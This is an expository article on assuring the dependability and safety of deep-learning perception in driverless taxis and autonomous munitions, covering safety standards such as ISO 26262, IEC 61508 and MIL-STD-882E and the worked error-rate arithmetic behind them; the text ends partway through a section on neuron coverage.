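# Dependability and security assurance for autonomous weapons, driverless cars and other safety-critical deep learning systems

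## What has to be assured in a driverless car or an autonomous weapon

In safety engineering, assurance means justifying a claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated bound. Engineers have long done this for aircraft controls, railway signals and nuclear shutdown systems, largely by checking a design against a written specification of what it must do. Driverless cars and some recent weapons depend on deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Nobody has managed to write such a specification for the tasks these networks perform, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera picture or telling a tank from a lorry.

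A rule for a car's braking controller can state that, when the driving software requests a certain deceleration, brake pressure must reach a certain value within a certain number of milliseconds. Anyone with a recording of the controller's inputs and outputs can then check whether it followed the rule. Developers train a network to detect pedestrians because they cannot write a comparable rule for identifying people from the brightness of pixels. Such a rule would have to cover a child half hidden by a van, a man in a wheelchair and a woman carrying a mattress.

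In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) contrast the deductive specification of conventional software with the inductive specification of learned models. For conventional software, somebody states the behaviour and programmers write code to match. For a learned model, the only specification is implicit in the data set and the training objective.

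### From examples to an output

A deep network does arithmetic in a series of layers. A camera image enters as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. In a detector, the last layer outputs a list of boxes on the image, each with a class ("pedestrian", "cyclist") and a score between 0 and 1.

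The weights start out random. Training uses images on which people have already marked the right boxes. A loss function ℓ turns the gap between the network's output and the label into a single number, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that makes this number smaller, over and over. With *n* labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a network *f* with weights *w*, training looks for the *w* that minimises

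(1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ ).

The sum includes only the *n* examples. Developers hope that a network that works on these examples will also work on similar pictures, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that no strong method exists to guarantee this.

To estimate how well a network will handle new data, developers keep back part of the labelled data, never train on it, and score the finished network on it. The two most important figures for a pedestrian detector are recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, and precision, the share of its reported pedestrians that are real. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the car acts on detections with a confidence score of at least 0.3 instead of 0.7, it will miss fewer people but brake for more shadows.

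The detector is one link in a chain of perception, decision and action. In Bloomfield and Rushby's outline of a self-driving car, the perception subsystem builds a "local model" of the road layout, the signs, the other road users and what they seem about to do. A "domain model" describes how road users move, including the physics of braking and tyre friction and an allowance for human reaction time. The action subsystem uses both models to choose a manoeuvre, then operates the accelerator, brakes and steering. Everything after the detector relies on the local model being correct, so if a person is missing from it, the car can drive into them even though the braking controller meets its specification.

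### A taxi's pedestrian detector and a munition's target recogniser

The detector in a driverless taxi receives camera images, usually along with radar returns and laser distance measurements (lidar). Many times a second, it outputs the positions of the people around the car, each with a confidence score. A tracker joins these detections into paths, and a planner uses the paths to slow, stop or steer the car without human approval.

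A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears. Its target recogniser receives video or infrared images from the drone's own camera, taken from changing heights and often of people who are trying to hide. It outputs a box, a class such as "tank", and a score. Weapons differ in who or what acts on that output. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), human operators did most of the flying with earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and gave up control only for the final dive. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out the whole mission cycle alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. The same recogniser could be used with or without an operator making that decision. An operator can reject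 a wrong box, but without one the error can lead directly to a strike.

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This wording follows the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems")* (2023), and the draft text in the UN talks in Geneva is close to it ("identify, select and engage", as ThePrint reported in March 2026). Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the American definitions, an operator who picks out a particular formation of tanks has selected the target, and a munition that then homes in on that formation is only semi-autonomous. A munition sent to attack any tank of a given model within a given area is autonomous, even though a human chose the model, place and time, because choosing a model does not count as selecting a target.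 The autonomous munition is harder to assure because its recogniser's output determines what the warhead hits.

Autonomy of this kind does not require a learned model. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the same definition. Engineers can specify a radar signal by its frequency and pulse pattern, but they have no comparable way to specify what a lorry full of soldiers looks like. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon that relies on a learned recogniser. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, as one. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone and that the V2U comes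 closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It is more definite about the recognition component, saying that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine.

### Dependability and security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for what can go wrong. It defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted", and gives a test for it: the system's failures must be no more frequent and no more severe than is acceptable. Its five attributes are availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, maintained against deliberate attack. Dependability and security overlap in integrity and availability. For example, a broken sensor or a jammer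 can make a system unavailable.

| Attribute | Taxi's pedestrian detector | Munition's target recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Availability: readiness for correct service | Detections arrive whenever the taxi is moving, in rain and low sun too | The recogniser is working when the munition reaches its search area, even under jamming |
| Reliability: continuity of correct service | The detector keeps hold of a pedestrian from first sight until the car has passed | The recogniser keeps one vehicle in the same class throughout the approach |
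| Safety: absence of catastrophic consequences | Nobody comes to harm because of a missed pedestrian or a phantom one | The weapon does not strike people or objects that its operators did not intend to attack |
| Integrity: absence of improper alterations | Weights and camera settings match the developer's release | Weights, target classes and search area match what the commander approved |
| Maintainability: ability to undergo repair and change | The developer can correct a known weakness without creating new ones | The army can add a new vehicle or decoy between missions |
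| Confidentiality: no unauthorised disclosure | Footage of passers-by and the weights stay private | An enemy who recovers the wreck cannot read out the weights or the target list |

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, a definition that fits weapons awkwardly because a warhead is meant to cause such consequences. For a weapon, safety therefore has to mean avoiding unintended engagement, the use of force against persons or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The American definition of unintended engagement also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

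The attributes also conflict. A munition that never fires or a taxi that stays parked has a perfect safety record but no availability. For the Department of Defense, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission. A taxi in service must also do more than avoid collisions. The City of San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a harm that a car can cause without touching anyone.

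### Fault, error and failure

A fault is something in the system that causes an error, which is a wrong internal state. A failure is the resulting departure from expected behaviour. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors disappear before they affect the system's external behaviour.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. The radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar classified her as "other" at 5.2 seconds. The lidar label changed to vehicle at 4.2 seconds, alternated between vehicle and other until 2.7, then became bicycle at 2.6, unknown at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2. Neither sensor classified her as a pedestrian at any point in this sequence. The software merged the sensor data using a priority scheme that preferred one sensor and then another,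 and because the label kept changing, the tracker never established a path for her. Bloomfield and Rushby take the episode as a lesson in merging sensors. In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, the merging scheme was a fault, the unstable label and the missing path were errors, and the collision was the failure.

There were other faults too, because the chain repeats at every level. A component's failure is a fault in the larger system that depends on it. The sensors' own classifiers failed when they mislabelled the pedestrian, and each wrong label then entered the merging software as an external fault. A safety engineer therefore has to ask separately whether the detector failed and whether the car failed. If the detector misses an object and the next image corrects the mistake, the detector has failed, but the car has had only an internal error.

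Faults are hard to locate in a learned model. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In hand-written code an investigator can often point to a faulty line, but no single weight in a network is wrong in that sense. The investigator may suspect that the training set held too few people pushing bicycles, or that the labellers had no agreed rule for them. The practical way to test that suspicion is to change the data, retrain the model and test it again. Until somebody does, the fault remains in the car, dormant on most trips.

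In the same scheme, an attack is a malicious external fault. It usually does damage only if the system already has an internal fault, called a vulnerability. For example, small stickers on a traffic sign are an external fault that can make a classifier misread the sign, and the classifier's sensitivity to them is the vulnerability.

### Verification, validation and the formal specification

A requirement states what a system must bring about or prevent in the world. For example, a driverless taxi must not hit pedestrians. A specification states how the system and its parts must behave to meet the requirement. It is formal when it is precise enough to check every output against it. According to Kroll and Berzins, an engineer can write a formal specification by defining either which output belongs to each input or the rules of computation that the program must follow.

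Verification checks that the system meets its requirements, in practice by way of the specification. Validation checks that those requirements are the right ones. Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, but validation cannot, because it rests on assumptions about the surroundings. They split verification into three tasks, all of which make sense for a car's brakes. The first is to check that brakes that obey the pressure rules would stop the car in the required distance, given assumptions about tyres and road. The second is to check that the code obeys those rules, and the third is to check that nothing else in the code, such as an unused library function, does harm.

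"Report every pedestrian within sixty metres" is a requirement for the detector but not a specification, because nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels and only a person looking at the scene can apply it. There is then nothing to check the weights against. As Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" The check for harmful extras also fails, because no individual weight traces back to a requirement. The same gap affects software safety standards.

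Avižienis and colleagues call the task of deciding whether a test output is right the oracle problem. For hand-written software, the specification usually settles the question. Tests of a detector rely instead on human judgement, recorded as labels for each image. These labels are a weak substitute for a specification, because training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label them, and a car on the road has no labels to check its detector against.

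Labels also require a list of classes. A classifier with *n* classes will eventually encounter an object that belongs to none of them, and Kroll and Berzins note that it must then give a wrong answer unless its designers have provided a "none of the above" option. For a munition, that object might be an ambulance built on the same chassis as a troop carrier.

Kroll and Berzins find that systems built from data are harder to verify but have one advantage. Developers can question how the examples were collected, measured and labelled, and correct any problems they find. Assumptions about the world can be harder to spot in a hand-written rule.

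### Measured accuracy and assurance

The same recall can have different consequences depending on whether a detector's misses are isolated or consecutive. Suppose a detector misses a visible pedestrian in one image out of a thousand, a recall of 99.9 per cent, and the camera delivers ten images a second. In an hour with a pedestrian in view, it misses the pedestrian in about 36 of 36,000 images. If the misses are isolated, the tracker bridges each gap of a tenth of a second. If they all come from one person whose dark coat matches the wall behind, they may be consecutive, and the car then has no pedestrian in its local model for 3.6 seconds, during which it travels 50 metres at 50 kilometres an hour.

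An assurance claim has to set a limit on how often harm will occur in the conditions of use, and it needs reasons for believing that the limit will hold. Bloomfield and Rushby give "no more than once in a million demands" as an example of such a limit. They welcome the recent work that has made AI systems more reliable but say that it does not amount to assurance, because a better score does not by itself justify a limit on the frequency of harm. Kroll and Berzins hold that performance in real use is necessarily lower than in the laboratory. "Usually" would be more accurate, since a developer can build a test set that is harder than the average street. But a munition's developer is in a poor position to do so, because the enemy can change what the targets look like after the test.

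Engineers disagree about what should justify trust in a system that relies on a neural network. Some try to establish confidence in the network itself through careful training, analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands the inside of a network well enough for that. They would rather trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that can be checked. They concede that this is difficult, because a component that checks whether a driverless taxi is about to hit someone has to know where that person is, and may need a learned model to find out.

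## How much failure is acceptable, and who sets the figure

Bloomfield and Rushby treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency. When the harm is a death, the severity is fixed, so limiting the risk means limiting how often deaths occur. Safety engineers work towards that limit through hazard analysis, which comes before any testing or proof.

The analysis starts with a function, such as pedestrian detection, and a list of the ways it can go wrong. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the usual methods for drawing up the list: brainstorming, a review of how each component could fail, the fault history of earlier products, and field studies. For the taxi's detector, the list would include missing a pedestrian, detecting one who isn't there, detecting one too late, and getting a pedestrian's position wrong by a metre. The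 team then pairs each malfunction with situations in which it could hurt someone. Braking suddenly for a pedestrian who isn't there hardly matters on an empty street, but it could kill the passengers on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The team rates the risk of each pair, and the rating determines how much work the developer must do to justify trust in the function.

This procedure suits a learned model fairly well because the team needs to know what the detector can output, not how it works inside. However, the list of situations on a public road is open-ended, and the rating is a bigger problem.

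### Failure rates in IEC 61508 and civil aviation

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | Rare use: probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
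| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

A taxi's detector works continuously, so the hourly rates would apply to it. The strict end of SIL 3 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of nonstop driving by one car. The right-hand column covers functions that act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown.

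To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety function to the risk they can tolerate. Suppose a chemical vessel would burst once in ten years without its shutdown system, and one burst in 50,000 years is tolerable. The shutdown system may then fail only once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which falls within SIL 3. IEC 61508 does not set the tolerable frequency. The draft third edition (BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*) leaves the selection of levels to each industry because choosing them requires detailed knowledge of the application. The 2010 edition remains in force, and voting on its replacement closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

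In civil aviation, regulators set the figure. For large aircraft, American and European regulators require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which they put at about one in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from the accident record, which showed about one serious accident in a million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of those accidents caused by faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, so all the systems together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them. The US Federal Aviation Administration kept the figure when it reissued its guidance in 2024.

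The one-in-a-billion target applies to a single failure condition. Holding a whole driverless car to it would require a failure rate a hundred times lower than regulators allow for all of an airliner's systems combined. Showing by testing that a system meets such a target is a separate and much harder problem.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers use ISO 26262, the automotive adaptation of IEC 61508. Under it, the developer rates each hazardous event on three factors. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, or how often the situation arises, runs from E0 to E4 (more than a tenth of driving time). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

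The sum of the three numbers determines the grade. A sum of ten, the maximum, gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. For lower sums, the developer needs only normal quality management, as Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) explain in *Safely Entering the Deep*.

Suppose a car with an attentive driver loses its pedestrian detection in town. The severity is S3 and the exposure E4. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 means that at least 90 per cent of drivers or other traffic participants can usually avoid the harm. If the team settles on C2, the three ratings add up to nine, which gives ASIL C. Without the driver, controllability becomes C3 and the grade rises to ASIL D. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that engineers must then reanalyse components from existing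 models, because these inherit higher grades than their designers had in mind.

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware faults, at less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, the top grade, but for software it prescribes methods of development and checking. A detector could therefore be rated ASIL D without anyone having stated how often it may miss a pedestrian. The standard also covers only malfunctions and excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems (ISO, 2026). A network that runs as its developers built it but overlooks someone in a dark coat may not count as malfunctioning. The 2018 edition is in force, and a twelve-week ballot on a draft replacement for its part on supporting processes began on 14 October 2026.

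Once every hazard in a driverless car scores C3, controllability no longer distinguishes a car that can stop safely after a fault from one that cannot. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two measures to account for the driver's absence. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a fallback system and reach a safe state before a fault causes harm. They grade it from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable fallback), using the lower confidence bound on the success rate. Each grade applies to one family of faults and one part of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, light and speed in which the vehicle is supposed to work. They also record the gap between the grade the design is meant to achieve and the grade the evidence supports. A lorry designed to pull onto the hard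 shoulder might be graded T1 by design but only T2 where parked vehicles block the way. Predictability, the second measure, is how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the vehicle's next move.

Both measures would be more informative than a column of C3s. But a fallback system takes over only after something has detected a fault, and a detector that misses a pedestrian usually gives no sign of it. The classes also lack fixed thresholds. Shinde and colleagues want these calibrated to "stakeholder risk tolerance", among other things, so somebody still has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

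### Autonomy as a grading factor in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the system safety standard for American military equipment, rates risk by combining four categories of severity with levels of probability. Any mishap that could kill someone is catastrophic. Its risk is high if its probability is "occasional", serious if "remote", and medium if "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. The risk falls below medium only if the designers eliminate the hazard.

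These probability levels are awkward to apply to munitions, which fly only once. Suppose one launch in a thousand ends in a strike on the wrong people. For a single munition, such a strike is unlikely but possible, so its probability is "remote" and the risk is serious. Across a stock of 10,000 munitions, about ten such strikes will happen. That fits the standard's description of "occasional" for a whole fleet, which makes the risk high.

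The Department of Defense assigns software a criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5, based on severity and how much control the software has over the hardware. It does not rely on probability alone for software, because historical data cannot supply a failure rate for a single software function.

| Software's control over the hardware | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
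| Autonomous: no safe way to detect an error and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards or an operator have time to act | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another party completes the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, at index 3 they need not analyse the design either, and at index 4 they need only carry out safety testing. If a programme leaves out the work for index 1, it must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

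A munition's recogniser that triggers a strike without an operator has autonomous control and a catastrophic severity, so its index is 1. If an operator must approve each strike, the developer might argue for the "redundant" row and index 2. But that row requires independent ways of catching an error, and an operator who looks at the same blurred video provides only a weak one. Even if the argument succeeds, the developer can skip only the analysis of code. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) likewise raises the safety target for a ship when its software moves from proposing decisions for human approval to making them. In the American scheme, however, the index determines only how much checking the developer does, not how often the recogniser may be wrong.

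The version in force is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in their briefing *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard. A revised edition, 882F, may follow.

### Intended harm and the two ways to fail

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage, so killing the intended target is not a mishap. The definition fits less well when a commander strikes a tank knowing that people in the next house will probably die, because foreseen deaths are hard to call unintentional.

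The 2023 change partly addresses this. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that it added a definition of civilian harm that covers civilian casualties from military operations, intended or not. Developers must now identify requirements for reducing such harm along with those for noise or pollution. The plan behind the change mentions features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. None of the additions Hales lists sets a maximum rate of civilian harm for a weapon.

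A weapon's recogniser can fail by engaging the wrong object or by missing a valid target. A car's detector can also err in both directions, but the consequences differ. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that an unnecessary stop is probably less harmful than hitting a pedestrian, so when in doubt the car should act as if someone is there. A munition should hold back when in doubt, because a false detection can kill a family in a van. But a rocket launcher that escapes may later kill the operator's own troops. MIL-STD-882E addresses that danger indirectly, by calling for acceptable risk within the limits of "operational effectiveness".

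### Drivers, soldiers and shells as yardsticks

A fair safety standard for a driverless taxi would be the record of human drivers on the same streets at the same times. The average for all American driving in 2024 was about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one death in 2.8 million hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, old cars and fast rural roads, while a driverless taxi is a new car that works mostly in cities.

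Governments have begun to choose stricter standards. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent" drivers, a standard that excludes drunk drivers but sets no numerical limit. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles set an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours, three to four times stricter than the American average above. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one death in a billion hours, a thousandth of the rate they estimated for human drivers.

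Some people would accept driverless taxis that are only as safe as the average human driver, or slightly safer, because waiting for a better version could mean more deaths. If the taxis killed 20 per cent fewer people per mile than human drivers, each year of delay would lose that benefit. Supporters of a stricter standard reply that pedestrians never agreed to the experiment, and that a weakness in one detector is present in every taxi in the fleet, while a human driver's lapse affects one car. These are good reasons to require taxis to be safer than human drivers, but they do not establish whether taxis should be three times safer or a thousand times safer, and the stricter the requirement, the more deaths the delay would cause.

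The human standard for a weapon is a soldier trying to identify the same target. Soldiers make grave mistakes, and friendly fire caused about a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. A munition does not need to shoot first to save itself, and one that made fewer mistakes than soldiers could spare civilians. But the Gulf War figure is a share of deaths. To calculate an error rate per decision, an army would also have to count the times its soldiers rightly held fire. A soldier can also notice that a tank crew is surrendering, which a recogniser trained only to find tanks will miss.

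An unguided shell is easier to measure. Artillery officers describe its spread by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the rounds land. If the spread follows a circular normal distribution, the share of rounds landing farther than a distance *R* from the aim point is

2^(−(R/CEP)²).

With a CEP of 100 metres, half the rounds miss by more than 100 metres, but only one in 512 misses by more than 300. A commander can draw a 300-metre circle around the target on a map and check who lives inside it. A munition that searches twenty square kilometres can misidentify a vehicle anywhere in that area, so the commander cannot draw such a circle for it. It may kill fewer civilians than a barrage would, but setting an upper limit on the harm may still be harder.

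Governments have agreed on numerical limits for weapons before. Under a 1996 protocol on landmines, no more than one in a thousand of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may still work after 120 days. Manufacturers can test a mine's timer on a range because it runs the same way whoever is nearby. A similar limit would be harder to test for a recognition system, because its error rate depends heavily on its input.

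### Fifty targets among ten thousand vehicles

Suppose a recogniser sees 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are valid targets. It flags 95 per cent of the targets and 1 per cent of the other vehicles. On average, it flags 47.5 targets and 99.5 other vehicles, so about two thirds of the 147 flagged vehicles are not targets. The recogniser still classifies about 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly, but a recogniser that never flagged anything would classify 99.5 per cent correctly.

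If π is the share of vehicles that are valid targets, *r* the share of targets flagged and *a* the share of other vehicles flagged, then the share of flags that are wrong is

(1 − π)a / (πr + (1 − π)a).

The result depends strongly on π. In an armoured column where half the vehicles are valid targets, the same recogniser's flags are wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. A test on such a column would therefore be a poor guide to how often flags would be wrong on a road full of civilian traffic. To keep wrong flags to 1 per cent with 50 targets among 10,000 vehicles, the developer would have to cut false alarms from one vehicle in a hundred to about one in 20,000.

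Suppose a higher confidence threshold reduces the share of targets flagged to 60 per cent and the share of other vehicles flagged to 0.05 per cent. The recogniser now flags 30 targets and about 5 other vehicles, so one flag in seven is wrong, but it misses 20 targets instead of two or three. Whether fewer wrong flags justify more missed targets is a military and political judgement.

Suppose a munition with the original threshold scans 100 vehicles from the same mix and strikes the first one it flags. If its errors are independent from one vehicle to the next, it has a 52 per cent chance of striking a vehicle that is not a target, a 25 per cent chance of striking a target and a 23 per cent chance of striking nothing. Real errors are unlikely to be independent; for example, every munition that flies over a farm trailer resembling a rocket launcher may flag it.

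A criterion for the munition should limit the probability of an unintended engagement per launch, for a stated search area, flight time and mix of vehicles. The false-alarm rate per vehicle is not enough, because it ignores how many civilians drive past. The share of flags that are wrong is also inadequate, because it can be low merely because the area is full of tanks. The criterion also needs a minimum probability of hitting a valid target, or a munition that never fires would pass. The taxi's criterion should likewise limit deaths and serious injuries per hour or mile within its operational design domain, and set a minimum level of service. Developers still need the detector's recall and false-alarm rate to work out whether the whole system can stay within its limit.

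## What software safety standards demand and a trained network lacks

Since ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software, carmakers have to show that they developed it carefully. Part 6, the volume on software, follows the principle that enough rigour in development brings the remaining risk down to an acceptable level (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). The integrity level (ASIL) determines how much rigour is enough. Engineers draw the process as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. They refine a requirement into an architecture, then into small units, then into code, and test each of these against the design it came from.

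### A requirement for the brakes

Suppose a hazard analysis finds that late braking could kill someone. The team then writes a software requirement that brake pressure must come within 5 per cent of the requested value no later than 150 milliseconds after the request.

The architects divide the work among three units. One checks the request, one converts it into a pressure, and one opens and closes the valves. The architects also add a monitor that compares the requested pressure with the measured pressure. Part 6 calls for a description of each unit's behaviour and internal design that is detailed enough to program from. For the conversion unit, this would be a formula, a permitted range of inputs and a rule for requests outside that range.

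The programmer then writes the code under a long list of rules, such as no recursion and limited use of pointers. Colleagues read it line by line, and software tools trace how data moves through it. Testers choose inputs from the unit's specification, including values at and just beyond the limits of the permitted range. They also measure which parts of the code their tests have run. Code that no test has reached points to a missing test or a function nobody asked for. By the end, an assessor can trace any line of the controller's code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

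### The same steps for the pedestrian detector

For a pedestrian detector, "detect all pedestrians within ten metres" is a usable requirement at the top of the V-model, and a team can trace it to the hazard of hitting a pedestrian.

The detector is also a separate component of the architecture. It receives an image and returns a list of boxes, which other components can check for plausibility. An "end-to-end" system, a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands, lacks even this separation. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, advise against such systems because any structure inside the network emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when the developer retrains it. Tesla and Wayve have since built end-to-end driving systems.

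At unit design, the developer has no document that describes which images contain a pedestrian. A diagram of the layers and a formula for the loss function describe only how the network computes and how it learned. The program that runs the network can obey every coding rule in Part 6, but those rules do not cover the weights, so a code review would give the same result if the weights came from a network trained to find cats.

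Reviewers cannot inspect a trained network line by line because they cannot read its weights. Salay and Czarnecki point out that if the weights were readable, a reviewer could spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian looks like.

Unit testing at least produces evidence, in the form of a score on labelled images. However, Part 6 expects the tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that every failed test is serious, whatever the ASIL. A programmer who finds an input on which the brake controller fails can correct the code. A detector with a recall of 99.9 per cent on 100,000 labelled pedestrians has missed 100 of them, and retraining it to remove those failures may create others. Some of its passes may also be worthless, because a network can score well by responding to brightness if the pictures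 with pedestrians are brighter than the rest.

### How many of the techniques survive

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of Part 6, which the 2018 edition has since replaced. They assessed the 34 that apply to individual units, asking whether a developer could apply each to a learned model unchanged, after adaptation, or not at all. About 40 per cent could not be used because they concern the way people write code. For example, a ban on using one variable name for two things has no counterpart in a network. The other 60 per cent or so could be used, some only after adaptation. Testing at boundary values still works because the tester never looks inside the unit. Fault injection, in which the tester damages the unit on purpose, can also be used, here by breaking links or changing weights at random. But the highly recommended techniques that can be used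 unchanged belong mostly to the lower ASILs, so they are little help for a detector at ASIL D.

A simple count gives a naming rule the same importance as a formal proof. Salay and Czarnecki's later analysis, which counts 83 methods, goes some way to correct this. It gives each method *m* a weight *R(m)*, which is 1 if the standard recommends the method and 2 if it highly recommends it. *C(m)* is 1 if the method still works under a given condition and 0 if it does not. The score is the weighted share of methods that still work,

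Σ C(m)R(m) / Σ R(m),

averaged over the four ASILs. They calculated it for software that lacks a specification and for software whose insides nobody can interpret, but not for software with both problems, which is the detector's situation. Their figures do set limits for that case, if a method survives both problems whenever it survives each of them alone.

| Condition | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
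|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable insides | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, uninterpretable insides | 26% | 97% |
| Neither (limits implied by the rows above) | 0–26% | 49–52% |

The detector therefore loses at least three quarters of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. Each method counts equally in these shares, although nobody knows how much each contributes to safety. Still, the losses are heaviest in verification, where the brake controller gets most of its advantage.

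Both papers propose changes to the standard. The 2017 paper proposes defining each technique by its purpose, so "no multiple use of variable names" would become a requirement to use accepted ways of making the implementation clearer. It also proposes widening the definition of a hazard to include harm that occurs without a malfunction, as when a driver stops watching the road because the automation seems smarter than it is.

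The 2018 paper rewrites individual clauses. Before using a learned model, the developer would have to show that ordinary programming could not do the job. The developer would then write the strongest partial specification available for whatever is left to the model, along with requirements for the data. The developer would also have to choose the most interpretable model that can do the task and analyse why each test passed or failed. This analysis directly addresses the problem of the bright pictures, but it requires a way of seeing why a network gave its answer. Salay and Czarnecki accept that much of what they ask for is still a research topic.

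### Traceability and coverage in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, is stricter about tracing. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023), the developer must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. These links show that the code fulfils every requirement and contains nothing extra.

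Durand and colleagues give several reasons why this fails for a network. A network can have millions of parameters, and different inputs activate different subsets of them, so nobody can trace the effect of a single one. The parameters are learned from data, so a developer would also have to trace the data to the requirements. The intermediate layers also learn representations that match nothing in the requirements.

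DO-178C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests exercise. For the most critical software, it requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if thrust reversers may deploy only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If changing one condition never changes the outcome, the programmer has probably made a mistake.

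Ordinary code coverage measures are almost meaningless for a neural network. The same arithmetic runs for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can execute nearly every line of the program. Researchers have proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons (the small sums inside each layer) that at least one test image has activated.

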